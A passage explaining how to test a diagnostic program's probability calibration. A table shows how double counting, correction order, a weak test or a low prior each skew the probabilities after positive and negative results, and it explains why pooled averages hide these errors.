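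To check its calibration, the program uses a corrected prior of 0.30 for 1,000 new tested patients and compares its probabilities with the diagnoses, separately for positive and negative results. If everything is right, 380 patients test positive, and 240 of those are ill. The table shows the results each failure would produce.

| What happened | Probability after a positive | Actually ill | Probability after a negative | Actually ill |
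|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 0.63 | 63% | 0.10 | 10% |
| Each result counted twice | 0.87 | 63% | 0.03 | 10% |
| Correction applied after the update | 0.46 | 63% | 0.18 | 10% |
| Test detects only 60% of the ill in this group | 0.63 | 56% | 0.10 | 18% |
| Prior too low for tested patients | 0.63 | 77% | 0.10 | 17% |

If the prior is too low, the probabilities after a positive and a negative result are both too low. If the program gives the evidence too much weight, the probability is too high after a positive result and too low after a negative one. Applying the correction last has the opposite effect. Double counting and a weak test both produce the same errors as overweighting the evidence, but the errors from double counting should disappear among patients whose files contain no letter.

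Pooling the patients with positive and negative results would hide most of this error. If the model updated twice on each result, its average probability over all 1,000 patients would be 0.35, only 5 points above the true rate of 30%, although its probabilities after a positive result would be 24 points too high. Checking the groups separately requires enough cases in each. With 380 positive results, the standard error is about 2.5 points, which is small enough to distinguish 63% from 56%, but with 40 it would be nearly 8 points.
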